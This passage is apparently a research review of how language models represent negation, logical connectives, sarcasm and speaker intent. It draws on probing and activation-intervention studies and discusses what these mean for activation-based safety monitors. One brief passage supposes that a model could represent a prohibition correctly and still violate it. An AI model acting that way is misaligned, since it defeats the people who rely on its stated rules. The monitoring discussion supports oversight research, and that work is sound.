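The studies disagree about how badly probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and they also differ in layer, model and training data. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare the widest range of models in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, separately for each of Bürger and colleagues' six topics. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient threshold because 0.5 is chance level.

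| Study | Model | Layer | Affirmative probe on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levinstein and Herrmann | LLaMA 30B | 52 to 60 of 60 | 37% to 56% correct |
| Vicidomini | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14 of 28 | AUROC 0.079 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 to 10 of 32 | AUROC near 0 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | middle layers | Correct ranking |
| Bao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 12 of 32 | Success on 0 of 6 topics |
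| Bao and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | 13 of 40 | 4 of 6 |
| Bao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 4 of 6 |
| Bao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | 33 of 80 | 5 of 6 |
| Bao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 33 of 80 | 6 of 6 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, with the training data held constant, changing the layer alone can turn a nearly perfect inversion into a correct ranking. Layer may also explain some of the mixed results in Bao and colleagues' table. They read the model at layer 12, where $k$ is about 1 and small differences between topics could change the result. The same model might well have passed on more topics a few layers higher.

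The usual way of choosing a layer doesn't rule out a truth direction that reverses under negation. Bürger et al. and Bao et al. both picked the layer where true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group, calculated separately for each dataset. A layer can score well on this measure for both affirmative and negated statements even if the direction from false to true is opposite in the two sets. Vicidomini chose layer 14 using affirmative data, and it turned out to have a strong inversion. Developers who choose the layer for a harmful-intent probe using plainly worded examples could make the same mistake.

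The choice of layer can't explain everything, though. Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last few layers of a 60-layer model, where the inversion should already have disappeared. Their probe was more flexible than a linear one, their training set was almost entirely affirmative, and they read the last word instead of the full stop (although they found this made little difference). The model was also older. Any of these differences might be responsible, and nobody seems to have separated their effects.

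Model size probably matters too, but its effect is hard to isolate. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction to those of the form "x is smaller than y", although neither form contains a negation. In the 70B model, both separated in the same direction. Qwen2.5-1.5B was still inverted halfway through its layers, while the larger Llama-3.1-8B had recovered by that depth, but those two models come from different companies. Llama-3.1-8B also did as well as the larger Llama-2-13B in Bao and colleagues' test, so newer training seems to make up for some of the difference in size.

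A larger model can be less robust than a smaller one to changes in how statements are written. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, odd word order, translation and negation, then trained and tested probes on the altered statements. As the statements became less like ordinary text, probe accuracy fell fastest for Llama-3.1-70B and slowest for Gemma-3 4B.

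#### The probe or the model?

Bao and colleagues attribute the failures on negated statements to the model, since the same simple probes succeed with a more capable one. Haller and colleagues instead attribute them to the probe, because a non-linear probe trained and tested on negated statements in Llama-3.1-8B did as well as on affirmative ones, so the model must distinguish true negated statements from false ones.

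These findings are compatible. Haller and colleagues' result shows that a direction for negated sentences, $t_N$, or a non-linear equivalent exists, while Bao and colleagues tested whether $t_N$ points the same way as $t_A$, the direction for affirmative sentences. Even when the two point in opposite directions, as in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single linear read-out can handle both kinds of sentence if its training data include both. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences therefore has more ways to go wrong in a weaker model, but training on both kinds of sentence can avoid the problem.

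#### What balanced training data fix

Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements about cities to the training data improved probes on other topics. Most of the gain was on negated statements about Spanish words. Bürger and colleagues used equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements throughout. On topics left out of training, logistic regression was then right 94.5% of the time, compared with 93.9% for their own method, which estimates $t_G$ explicitly. For simple statements with "not", balanced training data are enough, and a special method does not improve accuracy.

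Bürger and colleagues' method did better than logistic regression on unfamiliar material. They put LLaMA3-8B into 26 role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent selling a house with termites, with and without a reason to lie. Among 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers, their method was right 95% of the time and logistic regression 79%. Negated and affirmative statements need slightly different thresholds, even along $t_G$, a problem that AUROC does not reflect. In the earlier tests, the researchers avoided this problem by subtracting each dataset's average activation. A monitor that receives one sentence at a time has no such average to subtract, so the new method also learns a direction for polarity and uses it to adjust the threshold.

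A probe trained on a balanced mix of affirmative and negated statements may still fail in a new context. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" and followed by "Answer:". For simple facts, the truth directions with and without these additions were almost at right angles. Most of the change depended on the closing "Answer:", since adding only the question left the directions largely unchanged. A monitor reads text in many contexts, so its training examples need to vary in context as well as negation.

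The truth studies all negate sentences in nearly the same way, by inserting "not" into a short factual sentence. They provide no evidence about phrases such as "failed to" and "I don't think", or about reversals in a later sentence.

### "And" and "or"

Sentences that join two statements also test whether a direction tracks the truth of the whole sentence. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements, both affirmative and negated, and tested them in Llama-3.1-8B on pairs joined by "and" or "or". All the probes scored above 0.5 on every topic. On three topics they did clearly better with "and" than with "or", which Bao and colleagues suggest may be because "or" is harder for the model.

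The test is easier than it looks because of how Bürger and colleagues built the sentences. A true sentence with "and" contains two matching pairs, such as a city and its country, while a false one contains at most one. A true sentence with "or" contains at least one matching pair, while a false one contains none. A read-out that counted matching pairs and ignored the words "and" and "or" would therefore get a perfect AUROC on each set.

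A read-out that only counts matching pairs can be distinguished from one that tracks a sentence's logic only if "and" and "or" sentences share a threshold, since one matching pair makes an "and" sentence false and an "or" sentence true. Suppose the counting read-out used one threshold for equal numbers of both, and every true "or" sentence had exactly one matching pair. A threshold between one and two matches would classify all the "and" sentences and half of the "or" sentences correctly, for an average of 75%. A threshold between zero and one would average about 79%. Bürger and colleagues' method averaged 75% on the "and" and "or" sentences. Their probe can't just be counting matches, because a counter would fail on the negated statements, but its success with "and" and "or" is weak evidence that it tracks the logic of the sentence.

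Poulis and colleagues found a clearer limit with sentences that require the model to count, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. A probe trained on these sentences reached an AUROC of about 0.82, so their truth was partly readable. A probe trained on a two-city version scored 0.57 on the five-city sentences. Truth was readable in both versions, but along different directions.

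### What reading alone cannot show

Bao and colleagues compared probes on Llama-3.1-8B with probes on a copy given random weights. The probes scored 1.0 on the trained model and between 0.50 and 0.58 on the randomized copy, so the structure comes from training and not from the probes. However, a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the direction the probe finds.

Marks and Tegmark found that truth directions with similar classification accuracy can have very different effects on a model's answers. They asked LLaMA-2-13B to label translations of Spanish words as true or false, and added a truth direction to its activations while it processed a false statement. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labels false statements as true with as much confidence as it does true ones. They derived two directions from the same affirmative statements about cities, and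 both classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The direction from logistic regression had an effect of 0.13, while the difference between the average activations for true and false statements had an effect of 0.77. Adding negated statements to the training data raised the effects to 0.33 and 0.85.

Intervening on affirmative sentences also fails to show whether a direction represents truth or only how likely the text is. Marks and Tegmark computed a second difference-of-averages direction from likely and unlikely text, without truth labels. Its effect was 0.70, nearly as large as the truth direction's. But truth and likelihood almost coincide in affirmative statements about Spanish words. On datasets where the two diverge, such as negated statements, probes trained on likelihood did worse than guessing. An intervention can therefore change a model's answer in the expected way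 by acting on likelihood rather than truth, so experiments need to include negated sentences to tell the two apart.

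## Intervention studies of how models compute negation

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe can read by changing part of the model's internal state while it processes a sentence and checking whether the answer changes. Such studies show that several small open models combine "not" with the phrase it negates, but often give answers that don't reflect the combined meaning.

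### Switching off and swapping

Each layer computes its attention with several *heads*, and each head produces its own weighted mixture of the tokens so far. If an answer changes when researchers stop a head from drawing on earlier tokens, the model probably depended on information that the head carried. But disabling a head can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to negation. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tried to limit this disruption by letting disabled heads draw on the current token and the first token of the text, which is a marker without content. This restriction is less drastic than it sounds because these two tokens already receive, on average, 64% to 80% of the attention from a prompt's last token.

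In a swap, researchers run the model on two inputs. They copy an activation from one run (the *source*) into the other (the *base*) and let the base run continue. To test a single concept, they copy only the part of the activation that lies along chosen directions:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + BB^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The columns of $B$ are the chosen directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. In the earlier example with two numbers, a favourable review was at (5, 3) and an unfavourable one at (−5, −3). Replacing only the favourable review's second number, the speaker's approval, with that of the unfavourable review moves it to (5, −3), which combines a favourable word with an unfavourable meaning. If the model then treats the review as unfavourable, it must be using the second number.

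The results of an intervention may hold only for the sentences in the experiment. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, copied activations from affirmative sentences into negated ones and traced most of the effect in GPT-2 small to heads in layers 4 to 6. By their measure, disabling those heads made the model less sensitive to negation on sentences built from templates, but slightly more sensitive on an outside set of 360 sentence pairs. Disabling random heads had almost no effect on either set, so those in layers 4 to 6 do affect how the model handles negation, but the study doesn't establish what they contribute.

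### Wrong answers from models that respond to "not"

Zhou and colleagues used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", each paired with an affirmative version ("An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a"). They wrote 162 questions in four wordings each. Every pair had two candidate answers, such as "frog" and "dog", and a model was correct if it scored the right one higher. The six models had around 7 billion parameters and no training beyond predicting text.

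| Model | Affirmative prompts correct | Negated prompts correct | Negated prompts correct with late attention off | Attention off from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% | layer 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% | layer 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% | layer 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% | layer 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% | layer 18 of 32 |
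| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% | layer 21 of 32 |

Adding "not" moved the models' preference towards the answer that fits the negated prompt in 95% to 98% of the pairs, even though their scores on negated prompts look like guessing. Zhou and colleagues call this *sensitivity*, and it is an easy test to pass. A model that makes "frog" 100 times as likely as "dog" after the affirmative prompt and twice as likely after the negated one counts as sensitive, even though it answers "frog" both times.

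Models answer negated prompts wrongly partly because attention heads in the later layers promote words associated with the negated phrase, which leads to completions like "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". When Zhou and colleagues disabled all attention from a certain layer upwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points, while accuracy on affirmative prompts hardly changed. The models seem to learn this shortcut early. During OLMo-2's training, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first and then partly recovered.

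Zhou and colleagues blame the models' poor accuracy on these late heads, but the heads can't explain all of the errors. With the late attention turned off, the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, even though the table reports results for the layer that worked best for each model on those same questions.

### How "not" combines with the phrase it negates

A model asked for an animal that is not an amphibian could arrive at "dog" in two ways. It could retrieve animals in general and lower the scores of the amphibians, which Zhou and colleagues call *suppression*. Or it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" that itself promotes suitable answers, which they call *construction*. Suppression alone would push a read-out for the negated concept towards zero, making a denied concept hard to distinguish from an absent one. Construction would add a representation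 of the negation that a read-out could detect.

They traced the process in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In Llama it runs roughly as follows:

1. Early attention layers copy information about "not" to the end of the negated phrase. By layer 4, a linear classifier that reads the activation at "amphibian" can tell almost perfectly whether "not" came before it.
2. Around layer 14, attention carries a combined representation of "not an amphibian" to the last token of the prompt.
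3. Between about layers 17 and 25, the non-linear steps in each layer turn this representation into candidate answers.

After the first step, the activation looks like the vector for the phrase plus a fixed vector for "not". A sum like this can't reverse a sign, as the product proof showed, so the model still has to combine the two vectors.

Part of the evidence for the second step comes from disabling attention at the last token, a few layers at a time. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when attention was disabled around layer 14, but rose when it was disabled around layer 17, where the shortcut heads are. To see what the attention at layer 14 contributed, Zhou and colleagues multiplied its output by the weights the model uses to score possible next words, a technique called the *logit lens*. The output promoted "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for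 "not located near the ocean".

They then had another language model check the ten most promoted words at each of nine layers. It found at least one word related to the negated phrase in more than 80% of the prompts. Among the most suppressed words, it found at least one related to the original concept in more than 30% of the prompts. They conclude that the models use both construction and suppression, but mainly construction. With 90 words to search for each prompt, the checker would find some matches by chance. But both kinds of match were most common at layer 14, where disabling attention also did the most damage.

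The evidence for the third step is weaker. In a manual search of about 20 prompts, Zhou and colleagues found interpretable features that promoted suitable answers for only eight. One such feature promoted "Windows" after a request for operating systems that are not open source.

The timing agrees with the probing results for Llama-3.1-8B, where the truth of the whole sentence begins to outweigh its wording between layers 12 and 16. The sentences and tokens differ, so the agreement is only suggestive. The brain recordings by Zuanazzi and colleagues, which Zhou and colleagues also cite in support of construction, showed a weaker signal for the negated adjective and no sign of its opposite. This fits suppression at least as well.

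#### A composed value that the answer ignores

If a model represents "not an amphibian" at layer 14 and still answers "frog", a monitor that reads the middle layers could still interpret the text correctly. This would help if the monitor is used to judge what a user means. It could be misleading if the monitor is used to predict what the model will do, since a model might represent a prohibition correctly and then violate it.

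However, a linear read-out may not easily recover the composed value. Zhou and colleagues also applied the logit lens, a linear read-out after a rescaling step, to the full activation at each layer. Even at the best layer, its accuracy on negated prompts was only 54% to 62%, lower than the models' own accuracy with their late attention off. The logit lens uses the weights that the model applies to its final layer, so weights fitted to a middle layer might do better.

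### Less attention to the original answer

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" and counted how often a model that had correctly answered the plain question repeated that answer. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they think these failures occur because the negation mechanism itself is often too weak to overturn the original answer.

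Intervention experiments on Gemma 3-12B-IT, a Google model trained to follow instructions, found that when a prompt asks what is not the capital of Spain, "not" has three effects at the end of the prompt. Some attention heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Certain neurons then promote a usual alternative, such as "Paris". This alternative doesn't reliably depend on which answer the question excludes, so the model may answer "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of France. Models were much more likely to give the excluded answer when it was also their usual alternative.

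When the model successfully changed its answer, the share of one head's attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% in the plain question to 8.6% in the negated one. When the model failed and repeated its answer, the share fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%.

That gap appears to be more a symptom of failure than its main cause. Yoon and colleagues took 606 cases in which the model repeated its answer and removed what five such heads carried from these words. The model still repeated itself in 94.9% of cases. Doubling the effect of "not" on 256 selected neurons reduced repetition to 58.6%, and doing both reduced it to 57.6%.

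The two explanations are compatible, because late heads could promote the original answer while the mechanism that should exclude it is too weak. The studies also used different kinds of question. "What is not the capital of Spain?" lets the model name any suitable city, whereas Zhou and colleagues compared two fixed candidates.

Yoon and colleagues also found that "not" shifts the activation at the last token in nearly the same direction whatever the question is about. At layer 22 of Gemma 3-12B-IT, the average cosine similarity between an individual shift and the mean shift was 0.853. Subtracting the mean shift at layer 24 raised the rate at which the model returned to its original answer from 4.6% to 41.8%. Subtracting it at the same layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had almost no effect (19.6% before and 19.7% after), although doing so at earlier layers did change that model's preferences.

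A direction shared by all negated questions is the same whether the question is about Spain or France, so a monitor that used it could detect that a negation is present but not what the negated sentence means.

### A product of polarities with a gate

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, looked for the product of two signs directly. In their task, the model reads one or three assumptions and a claim, and decides whether the claim must be true, must be false or can't be determined. They proposed that a model first checks whether an assumption and the claim describe the same event, and only then compares their polarities. Let $p_a$ and $p_c$ be the polarities of the assumption and the claim, +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. Let $m$ be 1 if the events match and 0 if they don't. The assumption then contributes

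$$r = m \cdot p_a \cdot p_c$$

and the answer is "true" for +1, "false" for −1 and "unknown" for 0. The factor $m$ acts as a gate that blocks the product when the events differ. Take the assumption "John did not visit PlaceA", for which $p_a$ is −1:

| Claim | $m$ | $p_a \cdot p_c$ | $r$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John visited PlaceA | 1 | −1 | −1 | False |
| John did not visit PlaceA | 1 | +1 | +1 | True |
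| John visited PlaceB | 0 | −1 | 0 | Unknown |
| John did not visit PlaceB | 0 | +1 | 0 | Unknown |

Only three of seven open models scored above 85% on every version of the task. Two others, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, answered "true" to almost everything. Doan and colleagues examined two of the successful models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct, so their findings come from models that can do the task.

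#### What the swaps changed

They used distributed alignment search, which Tigges and colleagues had used to find a single sentiment direction. For each quantity in the formula, they trained a set of 64 directions so that swapping the activation along them would change the answer as the formula predicts. They kept the model fixed and tested the directions on new events.

Because this training can find directions that produce the right answer for the wrong reason, the study also included controls. In one, the source prompt reverses the polarity of both the assumption and the claim. Their product is unchanged, so swapping the directions found for the product should not change the answer. If those directions instead held the polarity of the claim, the answer would flip. The table gives the share of swaps that produced the predicted answer, using the lowest result across the controls.

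| Quantity swapped | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer position | Qwen3-8B, answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the assumption, $p_a$ | 68.3% | 70.2% | 41.7% | 15.3% |
| Polarity of the claim, $p_c$ | 77.0% | 88.1% | 52.4% | 13.3% |
| Product, $p_a \cdot p_c$ | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Match, $m$ | 88.4% | 90.7% | 68.9% | 62.9% |

By the time the models answer, swapping the separate polarities works much less well, while swapping their product still works almost perfectly. This is strong evidence that these models combine the two polarities before answering. It is weaker evidence that they store "the polarities agree" as a concept, because whenever the events match, the product is +1 exactly when the answer is "true". Doan and colleagues acknowledge that the directions could simply represent the model's decision.

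They also tested whether the match and the product work together. They began with a prompt whose correct answer was "unknown" and tried to change the model's answer to "true" or "false". Swapping only the match or only the product gave the target answer at most 12.5% of the time. Swapping both gave it 62.8% to 98.5% of the time, depending on the model and the target.

#### Other negations and other contexts

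Doan and colleagues also tested constructions that the truth-probing studies left out. They learned their directions only from sentences with "did not", then copied the product into sentences with "didn't", "never", "did not ever", "failed to" and "it is not the case that". At least 98.3% of the swaps worked for each form. The result for "failed to" is the most informative because the phrase contains no negative word. It suggests that these models convert different negations into a common code. However, the test covers only the negation in "failed to", not the judgement the phrase adds.

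The product did not transfer between prompts where the events matched and prompts where they didn't. Doan and colleagues copied the product from a non-matching prompt into a matching one. When the two prompts had opposite products, the answer flipped in more than 99% of cases, as it should. When they had the same product, the answer should have stayed the same, but did so in only 0.1% to 13.5% of cases. Copying therefore flipped the answer almost regardless of the value the product was supposed to have.

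The training method may be partly responsible, because it included copies from non-matching prompts into matching ones only when the products were opposite. It could therefore have favoured directions that flip the answer after any such copy, and another set of directions might transfer better. It's also possible that the models don't compute the product at all when the events differ, since the answer is "unknown" either way.

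This suggests that a monitor could fail but doesn't demonstrate it, because Doan and colleagues swapped activations and did not train a detector. Directions that represent the composed value in one context may represent something else in another. A detector's training examples should therefore include both negations that determine the correct label and negations that are irrelevant to it.

### How newer and larger models handle negation

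All the interventions described here used open models with at most 12 billion parameters. Outside researchers usually can't change the internal state of the leading commercial models, so evidence about those models comes from their answers.

Yoon and colleagues tested two commercial models and six open ones. Averaged over six sets of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of the cases where it had first been right, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. The open Gemma 3 models improved with size, from 39.1% with 4 billion parameters to 62.6% with 27 billion, so the largest scored higher than both commercial models. But people rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model may treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the question without it.

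Training can also reduce this weakness. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B-IT to make larger corrections when it was more confident in its original answer. The share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on the type of question used in training and from 47% to 85% on other types, with little effect on general ability.

Some apparent failures with negation come from a bias toward answering yes or toward answering no. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models, most of them open, on sentences with "probably", "might" and "must". For example, it asked whether someone who is probably going to be at a party might be there. Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions where the right answer was yes and its accuracy on questions where it was no, so a model that always said yes would score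 zero. Only nine models beat chance on this measure.

Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points depending on whether the same question was negated with a negative adjective ("Is it incorrect that ...?") or with "not" ("Is it not correct that ...?"). Some of that gap may come from English usage rather than the models, since the "not" version can sound as if it expects a yes.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked whether they agreed with a proposal such as "He should rob the store" or its negation, "He should not rob the store". If a model always agrees with exactly one of the two, its agreement rates add up to 100%. The rates added up to about 92% for American commercial models, 116% for a mostly commercial Chinese group and 46% for four small open models, which often disagreed with both proposals. Elkins and Chun's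 main measure counts disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the act, so it greatly overstated how often the small models endorsed the act. When people coded a sample of the responses, they found that 38% of the apparent endorsements were not endorsements.

Elkins and Chun also measured the gap between each model's highest and lowest endorsement rates across four wordings, two of which changed more than the negation. The gap was 0.18 for GPT-5.1 and 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Grok 4.1, it was 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, but the Grok result suggests that some models may resolve a negation only while they reason. A monitor that reads only the prompt's activations would then miss the composed value, because the model would not have computed it yet.

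## Experiments with sarcasm and other non-literal speech

Only the situation shows that an ironic "Great film" is insincere, so researchers can test a read-out by keeping the words fixed and changing the situation. The read-out's score should then change sign if it tracks intended valence and stay the same if it tracks displayed valence. The most direct test comes from a project on robot faces.

### A valence reading under sarcasm

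Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Emo-H2A*, used a language model's activations to move a robot's face while the model was still producing its reply. They needed a valence reading at every token, which they got without training a classifier. They took 50 very positive and 50 very negative words from a list of human ratings and averaged each group's output vectors, the model weights that the logit lens uses to score each possible next word. The valence direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one.

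They also scaled each final-layer activation to length one, took its dot product with this direction, and adjusted the result to fit between −1 and +1. On words not used to construct the direction, their main model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings of valence.

The sarcasm test used 200 triplets made from a published dataset. Each item in a triplet is a sentence of context followed by a quotation. The sincere version puts a positive quotation after a favourable context, and the sarcastic version puts the same quotation after an adverse one. The third version follows the adverse context with a literally negative quotation. Because the context comes first, the activation at the positive word can already reflect it.

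| Sarcastic version minus sincere version | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| At the main positive word | −0.22 | −0.16 |
| At the last token | −0.19 | −0.20 |

The words are identical in each comparison, so the read-out can't depend on displayed valence alone. The drops show that the positive reading weakened, but not that it changed sign. With a drop of 0.22, the average sarcastic keyword would score below zero only if the average sincere one scored below 0.22. Even then, the change of sign would depend on where zero lies, which Liu and colleagues set using a small group of calibration sentences.

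At the last token, the sarcastic and literally negative versions had similar scores, with 81.5% of pairs less than 0.15 apart. This is only weak evidence that the scores reflect intended valence, even though both speakers are unhappy. A margin of 0.15 is wide when the whole effect of sarcasm is 0.19. The two versions also share their adverse context, so a read-out based on that context alone, without the quotation, would give them similar scores too.

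This second explanation is quite plausible because of how the direction was built. The output vectors also score possible next words, so the reading is, apart from scaling, the average score of the 50 positive words minus that of the 50 negative ones. It could fall after an adverse context because gloomy words tend to follow gloomy sentences. The next table gives the sign that each of three kinds of read-out would produce, though the triplets cover only its first three rows.

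| Context | Quotation | Words only | Context only | Intended valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Positive, sincere | + | + | + |
| Adverse | Positive, sarcastic | + | − | − |
| Adverse | Negative, sincere | − | − | − |
| Adverse | Positive, sincere | + | − | + |
| Favourable | Negative, ironic | − | + | + |

Only the fourth row separates context from intended valence, with examples such as "The film dragged on for three hours. 'Great popcorn, though.'" If the reading dropped as much for sincere praise of the popcorn as for sarcastic praise of the film, it would reflect the mood of the context.

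The main model in this experiment is also small, with half a billion parameters. Llama-3.2-3B, which is about six times as large, gave similar results, but both are far smaller than the models that leading companies deploy.

### Separate scales for displayed and intended valence

A weakened score could come from either sarcasm or mild sincere praise. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Literal*, avoided this problem by recording displayed and intended valence separately. They worked with memes, such as a cheerful cartoon dog captioned "another great Monday". Models tend to describe such a meme literally and miss that it is a complaint about work.

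In one study, researchers added a small classifier to a model that reads images and text. The classifier gives each post one of four labels, which combine positive or negative displayed valence with positive or negative intended valence. The label is then added to the model's prompt for explaining the post. On a single valence scale, sarcasm must share a label with some kind of sincere post, and in this study it shared one with sincere positive posts.

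The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on posts where displayed and intended valence conflict. The last column shows how closely the wording of the model's explanation matches a reference explanation, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Version | Correct four-way label | Match with reference explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 64.2% | 31.6 |
| One valence scale instead of two | 51.7% | 27.6 |
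| No affect classifier | 49.3% | 27.2 |

Removing the classifier therefore lowered labelling accuracy by 14.9 percentage points and the explanation score by 4.4 points. Some of the advantage of two scales over one comes from the test's design, since a classifier with two labels can't distinguish four classes. The explanations are better evidence because every version can write one, and on those the single scale did hardly better than no classifier. The classifier helped much less on a general test of sarcasm in posts with images, where removing it lowered accuracy only from 83.7% to 82.4%.

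The study doesn't show that either kind of valence is a linear direction, because the classifier has a non-linear layer. The model also produced the classifier's training labels, using readers' comments on the posts as extra input. The classifier therefore learns to predict how the model would label a post given those comments, which may not match what the poster meant.

Some designers give a linear classifier the result of a comparison it can't make by itself. In *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025), language-model agents estimate how favourable the literal words are and how favourable an evaluation people would normally expect in the situation. A logistic regression then receives, among other inputs, the exclusive or of the two estimates' signs, which is 1 if the signs are opposite and 0 if they aren't.

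### Reading what a sender wants

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether models represent intent separately from valence. In each test message, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The two versions of a message differ only in an opening remark that reveals which the person wants. Kwon worded this remark in eight ways, trained a linear probe on seven and tested it on the eighth, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising phrases.

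In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was right 74% of the time at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24. A classifier that only counted words was right 48% of the time. The probe also reached 100% in five other models from several companies. In a harder version, the sender only implied the wish, for instance by mentioning that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio. The probe's accuracy was 87% to 95% in this version, compared with 65% for the word-counting classifier.

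The intent direction was almost orthogonal to the valence direction, with cosine similarities of 0.08 to 0.16, so a valence monitor would pick up very little information about intent, even though that information is linearly readable. The intent direction shifts somewhat with the tone of a message. A probe trained on warm messages was right about neutral ones 63% to 83% of the time, depending on the model.

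#### Why the difference of averages failed

Qwen2.5-3B often didn't act on the intent it represented. It offered feedback on about a third of the messages whose writers wanted only recognition. Kwon tried to correct this by adding an intent direction to the activations while the model generated its reply.

The difference between the average activations for the two intents at layer 24 did not work, and larger amounts of it tended to produce more unwanted feedback. Kwon attributes this to the direction being entangled with the model's tendency to offer feedback. A difference of averages includes everything that differs on average between two groups of messages, whether or not it helps to tell them apart. Logistic regression fits weights to separate the groups, so it can give less weight to a feature that varies a lot within each group.

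A logistic-regression direction at layer 30 raised the share of replies without unwanted feedback from 65% to 98%. None of 48 random directions of the same length had as large an effect. But Kwon changed both the method and the layer, and did not test the logistic direction at layer 24 or the difference of averages at layer 30. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments on truth, the difference of averages was much more effective than logistic regression, so neither method can be assumed to work better.

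As a side effect, the successful direction cut the rate of feedback from 77% to 7% among people who had explicitly asked for it, in one of the two Qwen models affected by the problem. Results were weaker for a different pair of intents, wanting sympathy or wanting a solution. Probes identified the intent with 71% to 86% accuracy, but random directions changed the replies as much as the learned direction did.

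The study shows that the same closing words can produce different, linearly readable representations depending on what the sender wants. A sarcasm read-out would require this, but the study doesn't demonstrate one, because nobody in its messages means the opposite of what they say.

### Different probes, different rhetorical questions

The intents in that study were narrow, and a broad category of non-literal speech may not correspond to a single direction. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, using questions people ask to make a point, such as "Who would ever agree with this?" They used 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit, and trained linear probes on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish rhetorical questions from requests for information.

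Probes reached an AUROC of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 on the collection they were trained on and about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other, which is reasonably good transfer by the usual standard. However, the directions from the two collections had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.4 and ranked the same questions quite differently.

Yao and colleagues compared the 20% of questions that each probe scored highest. They divided the number of questions in both groups by the number in at least one group, and the result was often below 0.2. A ratio of 0.2 means that two groups share about a third of their questions, whereas random groups of this size would share about a fifth. The probes agreed somewhat more about which questions were least rhetorical.

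The highest-scoring examples suggest why. The Reddit direction gave high scores to long arguments that use a series of questions to lead the reader from one point to the next. The Twitter direction gave high scores to short outbursts such as "Wait, what?", but its second-highest-scoring example was a paragraph of genuine questions. Its highest-scoring example ranked only 230th on the Reddit direction.

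This is a problem for monitoring because a monitor acts only on the texts that score above its threshold. Two sarcasm probes with the same AUROC could flag largely different texts, and AUROC alone would not show this difference.

### Sarcasm benchmarks and their labels

Tests of models' answers differ widely on how well models understand sarcasm. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 100% of a set of hard sarcastic posts and GPT-5 Mini identified 99%, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano identified only 4.6%. But when Chun and colleagues asked models to name the speaker's main emotion in their sarcastic scenes, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 13.3% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 11.7%, about what random guessing among the eight emotions would give (12.5%).

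Recognising that a remark is sarcastic is easier than naming the feeling behind it, but the scoring exaggerates the gap. Chun and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their software couldn't extract a label from it, which happened with 37.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers across all types of scene. The model's overall accuracy was 13.0%, but it was about 21% among the answers that yielded a label. That is still well below the 54% of scenes on which a majority, but not all, of the human annotators agreed, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

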